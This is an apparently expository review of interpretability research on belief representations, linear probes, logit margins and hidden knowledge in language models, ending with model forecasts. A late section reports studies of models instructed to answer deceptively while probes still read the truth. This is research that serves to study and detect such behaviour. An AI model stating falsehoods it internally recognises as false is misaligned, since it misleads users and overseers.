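In Mess3, the chance that the next symbol is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. Anyone who saw an ideal predictor's output could therefore calculate its belief, so the fractal doesn't show that the activations contain anything missing from the output.

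### The process that separates belief from prediction

The other main process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows the position in the cycle should give 0 and 1 a 50% chance each for the first bit, and the same for the second, whatever the first bit was. But the observer still needs to remember the first bit, because it and the second together determine the third. The process has five hidden states, and an observer can arrive at 36 different beliefs about which one it is in. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol.

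Here the regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. They then measured the distance between each pair of beliefs recovered by the regression. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%.

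Comparing 0.95 with 0.31 isn't fair, since the regression was fitted to the beliefs. The 0.31 mostly reflects the process itself, in which beliefs and next-symbol predictions are only loosely related. The finding is that a regression could match the beliefs as closely as 0.95. Some of that closeness could be overfitting, because RRXOR allows only 1,046 different inputs of up to ten symbols, and combining four layers gives the regression 256 numbers for each input. However, the regression error fell as the network got better at predicting, which overfitting alone would not explain.

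The transformer's design suggests why the final layer lacks the full belief. Attention at later positions uses the activations of earlier layers, but only the formula for the next symbol uses the final layer. Training therefore doesn't reward preserving a distinction there if it doesn't affect the next symbol. In Mess3 the formula needs the whole belief, and the final layer still contains it.

The theory implies that the rest of the information should be available somewhere among the layers, but not which layer should hold it. It also doesn't require the information to be in a linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly even though a linear regression can't recover the beliefs from it.

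### How attention approximates the update

Updating a belief is sequential, but attention handles all the earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 still approximate the correct belief. Attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. The next part of the layer, which processes each position on its own, then transforms the result into something close to the correct belief.

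The corrections shrink with distance. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other states, every step back multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x. At x = 0.15, a symbol one step back counts 55% as much as the current one, and a symbol two steps back counts 30%. The attention weights in the trained network followed this pattern.

The theory also predicted when a network with a single attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) would fail. When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign. A single head can't produce them because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did learn an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed this. I find this more convincing than a good regression fit because the same equations explain when the geometry appears and when it breaks down.

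### Other networks and larger processes

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found much the same belief geometry in recurrent networks as in transformers. The processes they studied would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states, but only a few if described with mathematics like that of quantum theory. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, explains in a progress report that the networks represented the more compact description. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so "quantum" refers only to the mathematics.

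A belief about a board game or a conversation would need far more dimensions than a network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use fewer dimensions by keeping separate beliefs about independent processes. They ran five such processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so that nothing in the data marked the five processes. Each process has three hidden states, so one joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about ten dimensions, with each process in its own subspace.

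When the researchers added dependencies that separate beliefs can't capture, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. But in these processes, as in Mess3, each part's belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next output. The experiment therefore shows how networks compress beliefs, but it can't show whether they keep distinctions that aren't reflected in next-symbol predictions.

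### Does the network use these beliefs?

Like any probe, the regression may have found information that the network never uses. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested for this, and two studies from 2026 show that the concern is justified.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. A regression recovered the ideal beliefs well, with an R² of 0.93 when the symbols gave clear evidence of the state. But it did about as well on a transformer with random weights, and as well or better on a list of the last four symbols. In short-memory processes like these, the recent symbols nearly determine the belief, and even a random network passes them along.

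X also intervened on the activations. He replaced the activations at one position with the average for a chosen hidden state, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that state, using KL divergence (lower is better):

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | No change | Correct state's average | Wrong state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
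| Barely | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the first two rows, the activations at this position affect the output in a way that depends on the state. In the last row, inserting the wrong state works almost as well as inserting the right one.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) went back to the Mess3 network from the 2024 study. They changed its activations along the directions the regression had identified, by the amount that should move the belief from one state to another. The output barely changed, even though the same regression decoded beliefs almost perfectly.

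The cause is a familiar weakness of ordinary regression. For each independent direction in the activations, the regression weight is

covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty),

and ordinary regression sets the penalty to zero. Take a direction that hardly varies, with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 1,000. A penalty of 0.01 reduces the weight to about 0.1, while a direction with a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 keeps almost exactly its original weight of 0.5. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance carried 91.5% of the regression's squared weight.

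With a suitable penalty, steering worked, and the error between the network's steered predictions and the correct ones fell from 0.214 to 0.002, about as low as for directions trained specifically to steer the output. The penalised regression decoded beliefs less accurately, with about 40 times the squared error. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that steered best, but they had fitted every candidate regression only to decode beliefs.

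So the Mess3 network does use directions that track the belief, although the original regression mostly identified other directions. This evidence is limited because the intervention came just before the output and, in Mess3, changing the belief is equivalent to changing the next-symbol prediction. A stronger test, which none of these studies runs, would alter only an RRXOR network's record of the first bit and check that the prediction for the second bit stays at 50% while the prediction for the third reverses.

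### Evidence that networks merge such states

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion. They trained several types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further on small datasets where the label depended on the board. A network that relied on a full representation of the board should have tended to give different boards different labels.

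The transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.62 for distinguishing boards, where 1 is perfect, while one without that training scored 0.84. The networks were especially likely to fail to distinguish boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained them to output the board itself, the incorrect boards they produced often still had exactly the right legal moves.

This is consistent with the RRXOR result, since a network can contain a distinction without relying on it for a new task. The two results may be connected. If the final layer drops distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next symbol, further training that builds on that layer will tend to start with those distinctions already merged. Vafa and colleagues didn't examine the layers to check this.

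### From symbols to ordinary text

The 2024 experiments used processes with at most five hidden states and three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and no known list of hidden states. Later studies have moved towards real language in steps.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2, an existing language model, only numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. As the mean varied, the model's activations traced a curved path. Moving the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted spread much too wide halfway, but moving them along the curved path kept it close to correct. The activations therefore affect the predictions, but a single straight direction describes the model's belief about the bell curve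 poorly.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in readable English. He had one language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, moving to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A regression on the new model's activations predicted, with an R² of 0.49, the beliefs about the hidden direction of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made. The direction the regression rated most likely was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

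Most of this score comes from recognising the current direction in the recent text. A model trained on documents where the direction jumped at random, instead of moving to a neighbour, scored 0.41 on the same test. The 0.08 difference is the better estimate of how much the first model gained by learning the switching rule. Jerpelea did no causal experiments.

The evidence from unaltered text is even weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidate groups. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of the three randomly assembled groups he used for comparison.

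Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model towards a chosen corner. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. But the language model he used as a judge could rarely identify the second-person corner even in unsteered text, so the triangle may have only two reliable corners.

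## A language model that answers yes to every question

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with about 600 million parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, though only half of the conclusions followed. Yet one could tell the valid conclusions from the invalid ones by probing the model's activations or by looking at the raw scores from which it picked its answer.

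### The task and the probe

The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each argument had a true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit. Most edits added or removed a negation, which reversed the meaning. Others swapped two things, for example changing "the application builds and the module passes" to "the module builds and the application passes". The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, then had to reply with one word, YES or NO.

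The model also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that a program generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options did not change its answers.

The probe was a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one, was 0.964. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. Using a cutoff score to separate valid from invalid conclusions, the probe classified 89.8% of them correctly.

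Simple features of the text do not explain this score. Counting the words that a conclusion shares with its premises gives an AUC of 0.759. A probe on the network's first few layers reaches at most 0.60. The probe's score rises through the middle layers and levels off around layer 16, as expected if the network computes the verdict over the course of those layers.

But some of the signal doesn't depend on logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many false conclusions sound odd on their own. The best evidence that the network checks conclusions against premises comes from 46 false conclusions in which the same words change roles. For these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

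### From activations to a one-word answer

The network's last layer produces a list of numbers, h. For every token in its vocabulary, the network also has a list of weights, and it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get that token's raw score, or logit. The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

m = u · h,

where u is the difference between the two tokens' weights. A model that must choose between these two words, and picks the likelier one, answers YES when m is above zero. The margin is also the logarithm of the odds, so YES is e^m times as likely as NO.

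The verdict therefore passes from many numbers to one number, the margin, and then to one word, the answer. Neither step can add information, by Blackwell's point about processed signals. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUC of 0.887, only 0.076 below the probe's, while the answer had an AUC of 0.5. So most of the verdict reached the margin, and comparing the margin with zero lost all of it.

The model always answered YES because all 1,200 margins were above zero, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Villuri and colleagues found that a cutoff of 2.93, near the middle of the distribution, best separated valid from invalid conclusions. If we take 2.93 as the average, one standard deviation is about 0.64, and YES was about 19 times as likely as NO for a typical conclusion. YES was still 10 times as likely for a conclusion one standard deviation below average, which was probably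 invalid, and 35 times as likely for one that far above average. The model leaned towards YES less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, but it still answered YES because it always picked the likelier word.

Much of the information that doesn't reach a model's answer is irrelevant to it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. The models' activations revealed nearly everything about the scene, including objects in the background. The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly revealed things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the picture was.

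A margin is also a preference between two words, not necessarily a belief about the truth. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same log-odds while a model wrote out its working. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, and it predicted the model's answer even when that answer was wrong.

### Moving the threshold

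If one misplaced cutoff causes the failure, moving it should fix the answers. Villuri and colleagues left out each of the 30 structures in turn, fitted a new cutoff on the other 29, and applied it to the one left out. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

No cutoff could do much better than this. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the two averages classifies 80.5% of cases correctly.

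| Method (Qwen3-0.6B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 50.0% |
| Margin with one fitted cutoff | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 90.2% |
| Probe | 89.8% |

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC on the same conclusions barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples changed the order of the margins somewhat (the rank correlation was 0.79), but most of the gain came from moving their average close to zero. Reasoning at length did better than any cutoff could, so it must have improved the verdict itself.

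The cutoff that repairs the answers depends on the wording of the prompt. A cutoff carried over to a prompt with a very different offset gave only 63% to 75% accuracy. Setting the cutoff at the median margin works as well as fitting it, but only because exactly half of these conclusions are valid. Someone judging real arguments would not know what fraction are valid. An existing method that estimates the offset from placeholder text reached 55.9% accuracy.

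Villuri and colleagues conclude that small models acquire a bias toward yes when they first learn to predict text. Preference training could also produce this bias, since people like agreeable answers. But the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already said YES to nearly everything before that training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model did not have this bias.

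They then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this drop follows from arithmetic, because accuracy on a balanced test has to be 50% once every margin is on the same side of zero. But each model's AUC changed much less than its accuracy, so rewording the prompt mostly moved the threshold.

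### A different failure in a larger model

The offset disappears in larger models of the same family, but their answers still do not always match their margins.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when free to write anything | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
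| Accuracy of margin with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

When it could write freely, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8%, lower than the model half its size. The researchers counted 113 of its 1,200 responses as wrong because they contained neither YES nor NO. It got about 94% of the others right. Its lower score reflects trouble following the instruction to reply with one word rather than weaker logic.

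### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin to distinguish three possible reasons why a model's answers carry no information. Which repairs should work depends on the reason.

| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A new cutoff, or a prompt that recentres the margin |
| Concealed | High AUC | Near 0.5 | Only reading or changing the activations |
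| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | None, since there is no verdict to recover |

Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are mainly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part that accounts for the gap of 0.076 between probe and margin.

A method for finding hidden knowledge is useful only if it finds none when there is none, so the researchers built a task on which the small model should fail. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid from a given starting point, and the model has to say whether a candidate final position is correct. Every false candidate is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the candidate position scored exactly 0.500.

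Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis was an absent verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had apparently worked out some of the shorter paths.

The results on shorter paths also complicate the study's main conclusion that the output scores already contain most of what people call hidden knowledge. The probe's lead there is 0.118, larger than on the logic task, and the margin beats guessing by less than half as much as the probe does. When the model can only partly do a task, more of what it has worked out may be missing from its output scores.

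One result fits none of the three diagnoses. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so moving the cutoff cannot fix the error.

### Do models know more than they say?

Villuri and colleagues were responding to a series of studies that found more knowledge in models' activations than in their answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions in full sentences and looked for signs of error at each token. These signs were strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For trivia questions put to Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at those words detected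 wrong answers with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including questions the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. So the model could produce the correct answer, and the probe could identify it from the model's activations, but the model usually gave a different answer.

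*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge by comparing methods of scoring answers. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. A method's knowledge score, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a clearly higher K than every external one.

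One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidate answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability that it would say "True", did so in five. A probe did so in all eight.

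They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. That figure is a relative gap, such as a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, not the share of a model's knowledge that is hidden. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

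A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap. K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. The AUCs in Orgad and colleagues' study don't depend on a threshold either. Villuri and colleagues explain why a model's answers can be much worse than its output scores. These two studies find a different gap, in which the output scores are worse than a probe. Villuri and colleagues' logic task also shows a small gap between the output scores and a probe.

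The practical gain from hidden knowledge has been modest so far. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

A better prompt may also draw out knowledge that seems to need a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models using only their answers. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. A prompt changes the activations as well as the threshold,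 so reaching a "concealed" verdict may not always require access to the network's internals.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples that aren't used to adjust the model's own output scores, so this training may explain some of the gap between the two.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. They trained probes to label each word in a text with its part of speech. Then, as a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

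| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly anything, so its success is weaker evidence about the activations. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to avoid mistaking a probe's capacity for a property of the model.

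The check works less well for truth. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, because they rely on the same words recurring. Villuri and colleagues instead hold out whole logical structures and compare the probe with methods that need no access to the activations, such as word overlap and the model's own margin. That comparison is more relevant to claims about hidden knowledge.

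A probe can also learn patterns specific to the test. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found that probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than two models' own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On science and social science exams, the difference was close to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they know with hasty, definite answers.

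But *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a study of such tests, offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. It reports that six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA with an AUC of 0.715. A probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA questions can therefore learn what correct answers there tend to look like. Similarly, on a test of social bias where "undetermined" is the right answer about half the time, Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. A probe trained on the answer key can learn to choose it more often without any more information about any particular question.

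### When the answer's appearance gives it away

Surface features are an even bigger problem when models write freely. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion of each argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. The probes seemed to work, but the researchers also tested ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features had an AUC of 0.947 on new material under the strict marking scheme, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so many of the errors were easy to see.

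Marking the conclusions by shared keywords made the probes look better than they were. This rule marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, while stricter marking by two large language models put the figure at 5.5%. Because the keyword rule partly measures wording, a probe that detects wording will seem to detect correctness.

This is a good reason to prefer tasks with one-word answers, but it doesn't refute the earlier studies. Short factual answers such as "Volvo" are rarely wrong because they are incomplete, and Villuri and colleagues did not test their ten features on Orgad and colleagues' or Gekhman and colleagues' data. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, also stops a probe from succeeding just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, found that activations early in a model's reasoning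 added little to a measure of question difficulty across different questions, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Even a real internal signal may track something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, and its activations then look much like those for a true fact it recalls. Existing detectors had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on such errors in Llama, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association.

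A signal also doesn't have to be private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether one model would answer a question correctly by probing a different model as it read the question. This worked about as well as probing the first model, largely because models tend to find the same questions hard. Where the two models' results differed, probing the first model had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. However, these probes predict success before the model answers, which is easier than picking the correct answer from a list.

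### Readable but unused

To find out whether a network uses a property that a probe can detect, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by deleting the property. They trained a probe for it, removed the direction the probe found from the activations, and repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe could detect the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

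They applied this to BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Deleting the information about parts of speech cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while the random deletions cut it to 56%. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94%, so the predictions did not depend on it at this stage of the network.

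Probes for truth show the same split. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the model's activations. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how much weight the probe gave them and by how strongly they affected the model's True/False margin. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features changed 10.5% of the model's answers on average, and removing larger sets changed up to 27%. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

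The shared features influence the answer, but removing them did not make the model honest. In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, so it mostly shifted the margin toward False. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could read the truth perfectly from a model that never told the truth to a rival. Small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each strength.

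Villuri and colleagues did no experiments of this kind. They hardly needed to for most of their result, because the margin determines whether the model answers YES or NO, so the model certainly uses it. But to show that the model also uses the extra information that only the probe can read, they would have to change the activations along the probe's direction, leave everything else alone, and see whether the margin changes.

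## One inferred belief behind sixteen different answers

Probes need access to a network's activations and can pick up information that the network never uses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for beliefs in models' answers instead. They asked a language model 16 different questions about the same case and tested whether a single number could account for all the answers. For the strongest models, it largely could.

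Smolin and Wilder draw on interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. They leave open whether this account of belief is right, and test only whether the assumption predicts what models do.

### A single number for each case

Let z, between 0 and 1, stand for the model's degree of belief that something is true of a case, such as that a patient has kidney disease. Nobody observes z. The method assumes that z is all the answers about a case have in common, so that for a given z each answer varies independently of the others. For a yes-or-no question,

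logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Because β must be positive, a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. The chance of a yes is 50% when logit(z) = −α/β, and this value of z is the question's decision threshold. The larger β is, the more sharply the answers switch there.

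Without such restrictions, the exercise would be uninformative. A single number can encode anything if the decoding rule is complicated enough. For example, its digits could spell out the 16 answers.

Suppose earlier cases show that a question has a threshold of 20% and a β of 2, and the model gives a new patient a 30% chance of disease. A 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7, which is 1.71 times the odds for a 20% chance. The odds of a yes are 1.71 squared, or 2.94, so the predicted chance of a yes is 75%.

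| Belief z | Chance of yes, β = 0.5 | Chance of yes, β = 2 | Chance of yes, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 75% | 99.5% |

This example takes the stated probability as z itself. Smolin and Wilder treat it as a measurement of z that is right on average but varies from one answer to the next. They combine the available answers into a range of plausible values for z, then average the predictions over that range.

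### Three kinds of case and sixteen prompts

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the question was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, social science, it read the materials of an experiment, and the question was whether one group's average response would be higher than the other's.

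Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely this was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 gave the model an objective, in three framings with four settings each:

| "Say yes if the probability is at least" | "A miss costs this many times a false alarm" | "The bet wins this many points or loses 1" |
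|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

All the entries in a row describe the same decision. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has an expected value of zr − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). The threshold rule for costs gives the same cutoff. A model that follows its instructions and maximizes only expected points should therefore give the same answer across a row.

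### How much the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the method separately for nine models in each domain and tested it on about 100 held-out cases. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was the concordance index, which equals the AUC for yes-or-no answers.

The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Their chance of saying yes still rose with z, but slowly and noisily. Using two numbers for z instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

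Transfer is a harder test. For the 12 prompts with an objective, the instruction itself implies a threshold τ, so one formula can cover them all:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

The formula uses the same α and β for every framing, so Smolin and Wilder could fit it on thresholds and costs and predict bets, fit it on two domains and predict the third, or do both at once. For the strongest models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably, so predicting their answers requires examples of the same kind of question.

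This coherence could arise without any stored belief. Every prompt contained the same patient profile and an instruction to reason before answering. If the model worked out the patient's risk afresh each time, using the same rules of thumb, one number would still predict its 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their claim is about prediction, so it would be equally well supported if the model recalculated the risk each time.

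The number also doesn't have to be accurate. A model that consistently classified healthy patients as sick could get a perfect score on the concordance index, because the index doesn't depend on who has the disease.

### Do models follow the objective?

The fitted thresholds show how an instructed objective affects a model's answer. If a model told to say yes at 10% or above has a fitted threshold of 10%, its decisions match its stated probabilities. Of the three models Smolin and Wilder plot, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to this, and its thresholds differed little between framings. The thresholds of Google's small Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B were further from the instructed ones and depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. In a person this might be risk aversion, and Smolin and Wilder do not call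 it irrational.

A weaker model can give a probability of 60%, turn down a bet that pays 2 to 1, and still be predictable from one number. Its decisions and its stated probabilities both rise and fall with that number, but on different scales.

A weakness of the scale is that any systematic distortion in a model's stated probabilities also distorts z, because Smolin and Wilder define z so that the stated probability equals it on average. For example, a model might obey every threshold exactly but shrink the log-odds of each probability it states by a factor of 1.73. If told to act at 5%, it would act whenever its undistorted belief reached 5%, but it would state that belief as 15%. Its fitted threshold would then be 15%, and it would look disobedient. This can't explain differences between framings, since the same distortion would affect all three. But a fitted threshold in the wrong place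 could result from either disobedience or distorted statements, and telling them apart requires checking the stated probabilities against what happened.

### Forecasts that lean towards 50%

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report a distortion of this kind. At the investment firm Bridgewater, they built a forecasting system in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast an event separately. Another copy investigates their disagreements and produces a combined forecast. The system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions.

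According to Alur and colleagues, language models hedge their forecasts. A model might give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, or 95% to a certain one because "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". They conjecture that this habit likely comes from RLHF. That seems at odds with the evidence that preference training makes models overconfident in their own answers, but both may be true, since an election forecast and a model's confidence in its own exam answer are different kinds of report.

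The last step of the system is Platt scaling, which corrects a forecast p with

logit(corrected p) = a logit(p) + b.

Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues used √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. In their example, hedging lowers a forecast from 85% to 60%. Reversing that takes an a of about 4.3, so √3 would undo only a small part of the hedging.

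Later evidence suggests that the right correction depends on the model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same fixed correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts on newer ForecastBench questions. The average squared error rose by 1.68%, so these forecasts did not need such a strong correction. Averaging ten separate forecasts of each event lowered the error by 6.57%. It is safer to estimate a and b from a system's own past forecasts, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does, although the estimates can look better than they are if forecasts of the same question are used for both fitting and testing.

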